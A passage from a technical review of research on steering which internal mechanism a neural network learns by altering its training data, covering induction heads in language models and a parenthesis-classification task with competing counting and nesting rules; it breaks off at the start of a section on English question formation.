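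As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the heads' susceptibilities to pieces of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. At weights 2 and 4, the susceptibilities to other patterns stayed fairly close to those at weight 1.

All three alterations raised the loss on the original data. The increase at weight 0 is expected because repeated pairs are common and a network that can't use the repetition predicts them worse. At weight 4, the network had stronger induction heads but predicted worse overall, presumably because the extra weight on repeated pairs left less of the training signal for everything else. At weights 0 and 2, the loss diverged from the baseline at about the time the circuit normally forms, while at weight 4 it diverged sooner.

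The scores in this experiment came from a finished network that already had the circuit. Producing a structure that the original network lacks is a harder test, and Wang and Murfet tried it by editing the text by hand.

### Removing one cluster and adding another

The edits were based on a map of the susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues had treated each token's 16 susceptibilities as coordinates and plotted them with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing them to two or three dimensions. Most tokens formed a long, thin body. They called one group of spaces that stuck out from it the spacing fin.

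The fin consists of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented computer code. Tokens farther out along the fin have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model distinguishes spaces by counting the ones before them. They cannot fully explain how it might do so, or clearly attribute the fin to a small set of heads. They also warn that UMAP can distort large distances, and that the fin's prominence probably depends on how the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) handles spaces. To guard against false clusters, they drew the map with many settings and considered only features that appeared in all of them.

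Wang and Murfet first tried to remove the fin. They replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces before a line break with the line break alone. They then trained a new network on this text and mapped its susceptibilities on the original text, which still contained the runs. The tokens that had formed the fin were now spread out near one end of the body, and were much less coherently ordered by number of preceding spaces.

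The network's loss on the original text was slightly higher than the original model's, but on text without long runs of spaces the two were nearly identical. The network had apparently lost some ability to predict those runs and little else.

For the opposite test, they gave each closing curly brace in the original training text a 50% chance of being replaced by a run of 1 to 50 braces. The new network's map had a fin of closing brackets and similar tokens, arranged by how many such tokens came before. On the original text, this network's loss was nearly identical to the original model's. In both experiments the susceptibilities to numbers also shifted, although neither edit targeted numbers.

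The removal is the more convincing result because the maps before and after it use the same text. By contrast, the researchers mapped the brace network on the edited text, which contained far more long runs of braces than the original. Such runs might form a separate cluster even for a network that had never trained on them, so the new fin may partly reflect the test text. Mapping the original model on the edited text would show how much of the fin the network had learned, but the researchers did not report such a map.

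Wang and Murfet present the two experiments as checks that changing the training data measurably changes susceptibilities, which patterning requires. The spacing experiment supports this well. Neither experiment tests the inversion, because the researchers chose the edits by looking at a map and guessing what would work. A cluster on a map is also weaker evidence of a mechanism than an induction head, whose attention researchers can check directly.

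### The cost of measuring and a missing comparison

The reweighting experiment required a score for every token in its training text. To compute the scores, the researchers ran each stretch of text through the model once for every sampled setting of its weights. They sampled 1,200 settings (four chains of 300) for each of the 16 heads, so each stretch of text took about 19,200 forward passes. The total was about 7.7 billion forward passes, which used roughly 500 times as much compute as the training run.

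Wang and Murfet suggest reducing this cost by training a second model to predict the scores, or by reweighting the data only during a short critical period, but they did not test either idea. Measuring for analysis alone is much cheaper. Baker and colleagues measured every attention head in one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion weights for about $5,000, but they did not need a score for every training token.

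It is also unclear whether the induction experiment needed these measurements. A short program could apply Baker and colleagues' definition of a repeated pair directly. It would mark a token if the same pair had occurred earlier in the text, the pair was uncommon in general, and neither token was on a short list of frequent ones. Giving the marked tokens weights of 0, 2 or 4 would have taken almost no computation. Wang and Murfet report neither this control nor one that reweights the same number of tokens at random.

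The random control matters less than the missing comparison with the simple rule, because lower and higher weights had opposite effects, so the choice of tokens probably mattered. If the simple rule worked equally well, susceptibilities would still identify the right tokens, but nobody would need them to control induction heads. If the measured weights worked better, susceptibilities would contain useful information beyond the repetition itself, perhaps about which repeats the circuit handles. Without this comparison, the experiment is good evidence that reweighting repeated text controls induction heads in this model, but no evidence that measuring susceptibilities is better than counting repeated pairs.

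Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and two simple measures: its loss, and the change in its loss when they disabled the head. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out in the susceptibilities of a second-layer head, but not in the other two measures. This is a reason to prefer susceptibilities when nobody knows what pattern to look for, but not when the pattern is as easy to count as repetition.

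The spacing experiment suggests a way to use susceptibilities that takes less compute. A map needs susceptibilities for only a sample of tokens, and here it revealed a pattern that nobody had been looking for. Once the researchers could describe the pattern in words, they could change the data with a simple text replacement.

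## Other attempts to control induction heads through data

Wang and Murfet did not try simply looking for repeated pairs of tokens, but this can control induction heads even in a much larger model. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a billion weights but ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. They called the method Hapax, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model had far fewer strong induction heads and was much worse at copying.

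They mainly wanted to find out whether other kinds of in-context learning would suffer too. Changing a mechanism doesn't necessarily change the ability credited to it. Induction heads may form earlier without making a model better at using its prompt, and a model that lacks them may still be able to use its prompt. In three further studies, researchers traced the heads to particular training texts, added text for the model to copy, or varied how often pairs of tokens repeat.

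### Weakening or delaying the heads

Hapax omits the loss on a token if that token and the one before it have appeared as a pair earlier in the context. The token stays in the input, as in Wang and Murfet's weight-0 condition. Unlike Baker and colleagues' definition of a repeated pair, the rule includes pairs that are common in any text, so it applied to 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

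To test copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and asked it to predict the 25th. By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model. As a control, they trained a third model, ignoring the same number of tokens per context as in Hapax training but choosing them at random. At 5,000 steps, where the control run ended, accuracy was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for Hapax, so the effect came from which tokens the training ignored rather than how many.

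In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Many of the Hapax model's heads that still attended to the right token no longer copied it. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of ten in the normal model. A prefix-matching score measures only attention, so a high score doesn't establish that a head copies, and the same limitation applies to Wang and Murfet's count of induction heads.

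Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, chose the data with influence functions instead of a rule. They estimated how each training sample affected the amount by which one head directly raises the output for the correct next token in a repeated random sequence, considering only that head's own weights. In four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, they scored every training sample from the period in which induction heads form, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then retrained each model so that it did not learn from the highest-scoring tenth or so.

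Leaving out the selected samples made the induction heads form later or more weakly, while leaving out the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The procedure also worked for previous-token heads. It needs roughly one gradient per training sample, far less computation than Wang and Murfet's sampling. Tracing an induction head took 11.6 GPU-hours in the smallest of the four models and 47.3 in the largest.

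The highest-scoring samples were full of repeated structure, such as XML, LaTeX, program code and database rows. Some were meaningless, such as the same four letters repeated over and over. People who clean training data might well discard such text without knowing that it helps induction heads form faster. The samples that mattered for one induction head also mattered for the others, but much less for other kinds of heads.

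Removing the influential samples only delayed the heads, which eventually reached similar scores with or without those samples. When Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples during the formation period, the induction score still rose noticeably. Influential samples from earlier or later in training could also replace those from the middle of the period. The team concludes that induction heads form as evidence steadily accumulates, and that no small set of special examples triggers them.

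The Hapax model, by contrast, did not recover its induction heads within 19,900 steps. This is probably because Chen and colleagues removed some repetitive text for a limited time and left plenty elsewhere, while Şahin and colleagues removed almost all direct training signal for copying from start to finish. The patterning experiment left open whether weight 0 prevents the heads or only delays them. Judging by the Hapax model, reweighting can prevent most of them from forming if it continues throughout training.

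Şahin and colleagues had first tried and failed to suppress induction heads without changing what the model had to predict. When they penalised the prefix-matching pattern on artificial sequences, the model avoided the pattern there but still copied in ordinary text. When they penalised it on the training text itself, the scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting a head's weights whenever its score passed 0.3, but in a model with 160 million weights this produced three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as normal training did. The model kept learning to copy as long as the data rewarded it. This is good evidence for changing the data instead of targeting a particular component, at least for a mechanism that lowers the loss as much as this one does.

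### Strengthening the heads

In the opposite test, Chen and colleagues inserted copies of the influential samples at one point in training. Induction heads formed sooner than with copies of the same number of random samples. The two groups again ended with similar scores.

Chen and colleagues then generated artificial data of the same kind. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model and had another language model describe the patterns in them and write programs that produce new examples. Adding these examples raised the induction score at the end of the formation period in all four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Examples based on the largest model's own influential samples raised its score only to 0.521. The researchers take this as support for using a small model, which needs less compute, to choose data for a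 larger one, although they compared only one pair of models, which differ in size by a factor of about 11.

More artificial data did not always help. In the smallest model, artificial data worked better than natural data up to 50,000 samples, but natural data worked better at 100,000. The researchers suspect that the generated patterns had become too repetitive for the model to learn anything more from them.

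In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) used a hand-written rule to generate snippets of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. They added these snippets to the Pile and trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of following a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. The control models trained only on natural text, with the same number of steps and the same sequence length, so the models given snippets trained on less natural text. One further version repeated the 20 tokens in reverse order, and another mixed forward and reversed snippets.

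Sabry and Belz sometimes call the resulting heads earlier, meaning closer to the first layer, not sooner in training. In the two smaller models, the snippets moved the first strong induction heads about three and two layers closer to the first layer, and slightly increased the number of heads with a positive score. In the largest model the effect reversed. The control had higher peaks, in earlier layers, and 12 of the heads the researchers selected had a positive score, compared with 6 in the best model with snippets. Their summary that the method reliably increases induction activity therefore fits the smaller models much better than the largest one.

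Even models trained on the backward snippets, which contain reversed sequences, scored close to zero on a measure of backward copying. The highest score for any head was only about 0.04, in a model trained on forward snippets. Extra examples of a pattern don't guarantee that a head will specialise in it. Forward copying may be unusually easy to learn, since it already helps a lot in predicting natural text.

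### How much repetition the heads need

All these interventions change how much repetition the network learns from. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a rule for how much repetition is enough for induction heads to form. They trained 60 two-layer transformers, each with 50 million weights, on artificial text. They took the probability of each token given the one before it from real web text, but controlled how tokens repeated.

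They used two measures. Suppose token A occurs, token B follows it, and A later occurs again. *Frequency* is the share of all tokens that are repeats like this second A, and *reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by B again. For example, if 100 of 1,000 tokens are repeats and the same successor follows 30 of them, the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.3. Their product is 0.03, so 3% of all tokens complete a repeated pair.

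Reliability turned out to matter more. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. At a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 they did not, although 9% of the tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense, because if the earlier successor rarely returns, copying it is usually a mistake. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a curve to the boundary between success and failure:

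$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, the predicted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5. The reliability needed to reach that score is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. The curve is approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, heads had already formed at a reliability of 0.3. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so these numbers may not apply to ordinary pretraining.

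Repetition alone was not enough in another set of artificial texts, where the next token depended on the current one only through the imposed repeats. Even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, no induction heads formed by the prefix-matching score, though other measures showed partial signs of copying. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the tokens fell into categories and a few tokens were very common while most were rare, as in natural language.

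The boundary may explain why some changes only delay induction heads while others prevent them. Temporarily leaving out a tenth of the samples may keep the data above the boundary, so the heads still form, while ignoring every copyable token takes the training signal well below it. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring frequency and reliability in the altered data sets.

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for timing. The number of training steps before the heads start to form depends on the batch size B (the number of texts per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text):

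$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 128 such texts per step, it predicts fewer steps, about 1,300, but nearly four times as many tokens, 170 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

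In this experiment, selecting natural texts so that a larger share contained a repeated pair made induction scores rise faster and further once the heads had begun to form, but the heads did not begin to form significantly earlier. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

### Effects on in-context learning

Chen and colleagues report that in-context learning improved when they made induction heads form sooner and got worse when they delayed them. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the first 50 tokens. They call the results direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they concede that some hidden factor could affect both.

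The measure is a problem because much of the benefit of a longer context comes from repetition. Şahin and colleagues examined the original version from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens. This benefit of context rose suddenly in the normal model but shrank during training in the Hapax model. When they restricted the measure to texts in which copying could not predict either token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The results of Chen and colleagues therefore show that models with stronger induction heads make better use of repetition, but provide little evidence about the rest of in-context learning.

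Şahin and colleagues also tested the models on prompts with five solved examples followed by a new case. The Hapax model did much worse than the normal model on some tasks where the answer is a word in the prompt. For instance, its accuracy at choosing the first of five words was 17.1%, compared with 95.6% for the normal model. On 34 tasks where the answer is not in the prompt, such as naming Peru's capital after seeing France paired with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%.

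Even in these tasks, the right answer sometimes appears by chance among the solved examples, especially when there are few possible labels. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that didn't contain the right answer. The normal model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. Hapax was better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because copying labels raises a model's score on ordinary prompts and lowers it on restricted ones. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a text, the normal model scored 64.6% on ordinary prompts but only 2.7% on restricted ones, so it was mostly repeating labels it had seen. The most useful tasks for comparing the models are those where the restriction makes almost no difference. On eight translation tasks, the Hapax model averaged 6.1% and the normal model 4.3%. On four language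 tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, the Hapax model averaged 39.8% on ordinary prompts and the normal model 30.3%. These results give no sign that the Hapax model needed its missing induction heads for such tasks, although the translation scores are too low to show much.

Other heads may do this work. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning. Models need ordinary heads to repeat nonsense exactly and use concept heads for tasks such as translating words. With the ordinary heads disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Şahin and colleagues found that concept heads still developed under Hapax, with scores similar to those in the normal model.

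The Hapax model still had one strong induction head and about a third of the normal copying accuracy, so the experiment can't show that such heads are unnecessary. A stricter version also ignored the loss on tokens that resembled copyable ones. It reduced copying accuracy by 89%, but its average score on the 34 tasks was only 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with restricted ones. This version ignored the loss on 52.5% of the training tokens, and Şahin and colleagues had no control that ignored as many at random, so the lower scores could come from having fewer induction heads or from missing other useful training signal. For the main Hapax comparison, two more seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

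Controlling copying also raised the loss on ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the loss was 3.76 for Hapax, 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for the random control. Most of the increase came from the repeated tokens that Hapax had stopped learning to predict. On texts where copying could not help, Hapax had a lower loss than the normal model.

Strengthening the heads did not bring the expected benefit either. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best of Sabry and Belz's models with snippets scored within 0.3 percentage points of the control at every size. All the averages were between 22% and 25%, so these tests may be too hard to show a difference between such small models. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the snippets made little difference in the smaller models, and the largest model did best without them. The snippets also raised perplexity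 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on natural text, from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Some of this increase may come from training on a smaller amount of natural text.

Forming induction heads earlier does not guarantee a better model at the end of training. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of text with different batch sizes. Increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form in fewer training steps and lowered the final loss, but beyond 64 the final loss rose again. Batch size affects training in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the heads, and the researchers leave open whether forming them earlier changes what a model can eventually do.

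Sabry and Belz also tested whether their models relied on the induction heads they had. They disabled the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, which is one head per layer in models of this size, and compared this with disabling the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Weights | No snippets, induction heads disabled | No snippets, random heads disabled | Forward snippets, induction heads disabled | Forward snippets, random heads disabled |
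|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random ones in every case, so the models were using them. The damage was greatest in the models trained without snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads on which the model depends, while the snippets produce extra heads that can stand in for one another. However, the measurements are noisy, and disabling random heads improved one model's accuracy by 17%. At 500 million weights, the gap in damage between disabling induction heads and disabling random ones was larger with forward snippets than without them.

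A model may show a smaller drop without relying less on induction, because any induction heads left after disabling one head per layer could take over. Disabling all the induction heads is a better test of whether the ability depends on them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on artificial token sequences. With every induction head disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The smaller models therefore had no adequate substitute for induction heads on this task.

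## Choosing between two algorithms in the parenthesis task

Strengthening or weakening induction heads also changes how well a model predicts its training text. But when two mechanisms both fit the training data perfectly, changing the data can favour one without making the other wrong. Wang and Murfet tested patterning in such a case, using a task from Li and colleagues in which small transformers classify strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already used an ambiguous task of this kind in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024) to compare attention patterns with behaviour on unseen strings.

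### Two rules and 270 networks

The strings have even lengths of up to 40 symbols. Let h(j) be the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A plot of h is a path that goes up one step at each opening parenthesis and down one step at each closing one. The two rules accept a string under these conditions:

$$\text{counting: } h(n)=0 \qquad\qquad \text{nesting: } h(n)=0 \ \text{ and } \ h(j)\ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

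| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(())))` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | testing only |

Li and colleagues trained each network on 200,000 different strings, shown five times each. Half satisfied both rules and were labeled "true", and the other half satisfied neither and were labeled "false". The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Accuracy on this test is the share of strings that a network rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

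They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. For each combination they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind, but the test separated them:

| Layers (90 networks each) | Scored exactly 0% | Scored at least 90% |
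|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

Depth and weight decay had the most effect on which rule a network learned. None of the one-layer networks learned nesting, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied enormously. Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two, so neither rule is simpler for transformers in general. The number of heads made no significant difference. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, often moved the test score by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

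Eighteen one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed a third rule on the test strings, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the rest. They scored about 55% because that share of the test strings begins with a closing parenthesis. This rule would fail on many training strings, so the networks must have been using something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it.

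The paper describes rule-following in terms of distinct categories, but many networks fell in between. Only 53% of networks settled at a test score below about 20% or above about 80%, and three rejected every test string. An average score of 50% could therefore mean that half the networks follow each rule, or that many follow neither consistently.

### From susceptibilities to new training strings

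When two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet tried to change the two LLCs by changing the data. For each solution, they measured the rise in loss near it, which the usual LLC estimate is based on.

The susceptibility matrix X then has two rows, χᴺ for the nesting solution and χᶜ for the counting solution, with one entry for each training string. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution by the same small amount ε:

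$$d\mu^* = (-\epsilon,\ +\epsilon)$$

As long as neither row is a multiple of the other, the pseudo-inverse is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix XXᵀ contains only three different numbers: the squared lengths of the rows, a = χᴺ·χᴺ and c = χᶜ·χᶜ, and their overlap, b = χᴺ·χᶜ. Leaving out the constant nβ, the solution is

$$dq_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon}{ac-b^2}\Big((a+b)\,\chi^{C} - (b+c)\,\chi^{N}\Big)$$

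If the rows have equal lengths, then a = c, the two brackets are the same, and the formula simplifies to

$$dq_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\epsilon}{a-b}\,\big(\chi^{C}-\chi^{N}\big)$$

In that case, the change in each string's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. A string that raises the LLC of counting more than the LLC of nesting should get more weight. They state two conditions for this shortcut, equal lengths and no overlap (b = 0), but equal lengths are enough, because an overlap then affects only how large the change has to be.

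To estimate the gap, they took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, all with two or three layers, four heads and the middle level of weight decay, and measured susceptibilities for 1,024 randomly chosen training strings. They used the three networks with the highest test scores, all about 91%, as examples of the nesting algorithm, and the three with the lowest scores, 11.1%, 0.1% and 0%, as examples of the counting algorithm.

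They then looked at the strings with the largest gaps, described what these had in common, and wrote programs to generate more. Strings that were hard on the nesting solution tended to be correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. An example of such an "almost nested" string is

`(())()))`

Its path rises, returns to zero after six symbols and drops to −2 at the very end. Adding such strings should favour counting.

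The strings for the opposite purpose were less clear. Those with the most extreme gaps had the label "true", and Wang and Murfet could not see a pattern in them, so they used the "false" strings, which were nearly as extreme. In these the two counts differed by two, and the path spent more steps below zero than above it. An example of an "almost equal" string is

`))(()())`

Here the path starts by falling to −2, climbs back to zero twice and ends at −2. Adding such strings should favour nesting.

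### Retraining on the altered data

For the almost-nested data set, Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 strings and added each twice, replacing 36,600 of the 100,000 original "false" strings. For the almost-equal set, they report removing 67,100 "false" strings and adding four copies each of 19,000 new ones, which makes 76,000. Either one of these figures is wrong or the data set contained 8,900 more "false" strings than "true" ones. That surplus would bias networks slightly toward answering "false", which is the right answer to every test string. But "false" strings would still make up only 52% of the data, so the surplus is probably too small to explain much.

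They trained 100 new networks on each data set, combining 10 seeds for the starting weights with 10 orders of the data.

| Training data | New strings as a share of all data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 18% | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | 36%, from the printed figures | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks followed the counting rule and some followed nesting. When almost-nested strings were added, all 100 networks followed the counting rule, a difference too consistent to be due to chance. Both rules still classify every training string correctly, so the added strings did not contradict nesting. This result is therefore stronger evidence for control over mechanisms than the induction experiment, where the altered weights directly changed how much a network gained from copying.

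Steering networks toward the nesting rule was much less effective. Adding almost-equal strings closed only about 27% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, although they made up twice as large a share of the data. Wang and Murfet suggest that rarer kinds of strings have a larger effect when added. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested by their definition and about 3,700 are almost equal. This may be part of the reason, but nesting also seems to be harder for these networks to learn. Li and colleagues found that networks that ended up following the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the training strings. Anyone who needs to check parentheses would want the nesting rule, which the experiment at best made more likely but far from certain.

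The patterning equation assumes a slight change to the training data, but the experiment replaced more than a third of the "false" strings in one data set and about two thirds in the other.

### The LLC moved the wrong way

To check whether the new data changed the LLCs as intended, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original three-layer networks on all three data sets. On the almost-nested data, the LLC rose substantially for networks that followed nesting and hardly changed for those that followed counting, as predicted.

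The almost-equal data were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, both rules became simpler. The LLC fell for all the networks, and fell most for those that followed nesting. This still shifted the comparison in favour of nesting, so the retraining result agrees with the principle that the posterior favours the lower LLC.

The target was a lower LLC at the nesting solution and a higher one at the counting solution, but only the change at the nesting solution had the right sign. The susceptibility gap concerns the difference between the two LLCs, which moved as predicted with both data sets. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that the gap can indicate which rule a kind of string will favour, but not the claim that susceptibilities predicted what would happen to each solution. Even the support for the modest claim is limited, because random guesses would get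 both directions right one time in four.

Wang and Murfet suggest the limits of the linear approximation as a reason for this pattern, but the shortcut in the calculation could also produce it, even for tiny changes. Suppose that the squared lengths of the nesting and counting rows are a = 4 and c = 1, and that their overlap is b = 1.5. The shortcut reweights in proportion to the gap χᶜ − χᴺ, which changes the LLC of nesting in proportion to b − a = −2.5 and that of counting in proportion to c − b = −0.5. Both fall, and nesting falls more. The full formula would instead use the weights 5.5χᶜ − 2.5χᴺ, which change the LLC of nesting in proportion to −1.75 and that of counting in proportion to 1.75, as intended. Wang and Murfet do not report a, b and c, so it is unclear whether this happened, but they could calculate all three from the susceptibilities they already have.

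The susceptibilities and the check also measure different things. The susceptibilities concern the average loss on the *original* data, while the LLC on a new data set uses the loss on the *new* data. The two can behave differently even in the simplest case, a network with one weight w and loss w², whose LLC is 1/2. Suppose new data make the loss steeper, at 2w². The posterior narrows, and the average of w², which is the original observable, halves. The LLC remains 1/2 because the loss is still a single square. A susceptibility can therefore indicate a large drop when the LLC doesn't change. The almost-nested result suggests that the two often move together in practice, but the almost-equal result is a reason not to rely on this.

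### Other explanations for the shift towards nesting

The program that generated the almost-equal strings may have introduced a shortcut. As Wang and Murfet describe it, the program checked at each step that the path had so far spent at least as many steps below zero as above. A string that begins with an opening parenthesis fails this check on the first step, because its path goes above zero, so every almost-equal string must begin with a closing parenthesis.

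Half the "false" strings in the original data begin with a closing parenthesis. The share rises to about 85% in the almost-equal data and falls to about 32% in the almost-nested data, because almost-nested strings begin with an opening parenthesis. A network could reject most "false" strings in the almost-equal data by checking only the first symbol. A network that used the same check on the test would score about 55% without following the nesting rule, but the actual mean was 49.7%.

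This does not establish that the retrained networks used the first symbol. Li and colleagues found the first-symbol rule only in one-layer networks, and Wang and Murfet report that more of the retrained networks implemented nesting. But the mean score can't distinguish the two explanations. Separately scoring the test strings that begin with an opening parenthesis would distinguish them, because the nesting rule rejects these strings and the first-symbol rule accepts them. The first-symbol rule might also explain the general fall in the LLC, because strings with a wrong first symbol are easy to reject.

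Wang and Murfet retrained on only these three data sets and did not test additions chosen at random or by hand. A random control would matter because the altered sets contain many duplicates. The original data have 100,000 different "false" strings, while the almost-equal data have at most about 52,000, many repeated four times in each pass. Removing the same number of "false" strings and adding copies of randomly chosen ones would show whether the loss of variety affects which rule the networks learn.

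The case for a hand-picked control is weaker here than it was for induction heads, where counting repeated pairs was an obvious alternative. Someone who wanted to make counting difficult would probably add "false" strings whose counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by only two, the smallest nonzero difference possible at an even length. Both kinds of added strings fit that description but moved the networks in opposite directions, so the susceptibilities identified a distinction that this simple idea misses. Someone thinking about nesting might still have chosen almost-nested strings, which break the nesting rule only in their last two symbols. Only a comparison could show how often such guesses work.

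### Identifying the solutions in advance

Wang and Murfet stress that they steered the networks using only training strings that both rules classify identically. But to choose those strings, they needed networks that followed each rule, which they identified by their scores on the held-out strings. Anyone who has such held-out strings and knows that the right answer is "false" could instead add some to the training data, so that the counting rule no longer fits it. Patterning would be more useful if researchers could tell the solutions apart without these strings.

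Li and colleagues' main result suggests one way to do this. They looked for heads whose attention at the end of a string separates the positions where the path is below zero from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on the training strings rejected more than half the test strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that did so. It also requires knowing that the height of the path matters, which is easy for parentheses but would be much harder for a mechanism nobody has described.

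A network that has such heads may not use them to apply the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols, networks with one type of these heads got worse at rejecting the test strings, while networks with another type got better. In the second group, attention that tracked the nesting was interfering with the nesting rule. Two networks with the same test score may therefore use different mechanisms. Wang and Murfet measured only the scores in their retraining experiment, so their results show that the data changed which rule the networks' answers fit, but not whether networks that fit the same rule share a mechanism.

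## Choosing between two grammar rules through sentence types

English questions involve a choice between two rules, much like the parenthesis task. But for questions, linguists' ideas about sentence structure suggested in advance which training sentences might matter.

English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *does* or *don't*) to the front. "The dog does chase the cats that don't run" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that don't run?" This question fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "The dog that doesn't bark does bite". The hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?"

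The example comes from a debate about how children learn language. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), by Petty and Frank, recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear few sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet uniformly choose the hierarchical one, which suggests they have an inherent bias towards it. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. They also cite a study in which children aged four years and seven months or older consistently used the hierarchical rule.

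Researchers have used neural networks to ask whether a learner without a built-in bias would choose the same rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training data. The network turns a statement into a question in half the examples and copies it in the other half. A marker after the statement indicates the task. In every training question the main auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules fit.

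McCoy, Frank and Linzen used this kind of data in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020). Their recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, tended to learn the linear rule, while networks with a built-in tree structure consistently learned the hierarchical one. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers also tend to learn the linear rule. However, Murty and colleagues (2023) found that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training task. Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that transformers first trained on enough natural text, such as Wikipedia or speech to children, learned the hierarchical rule when they were later trained to form questions.

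### Changing the sentences that the network copies

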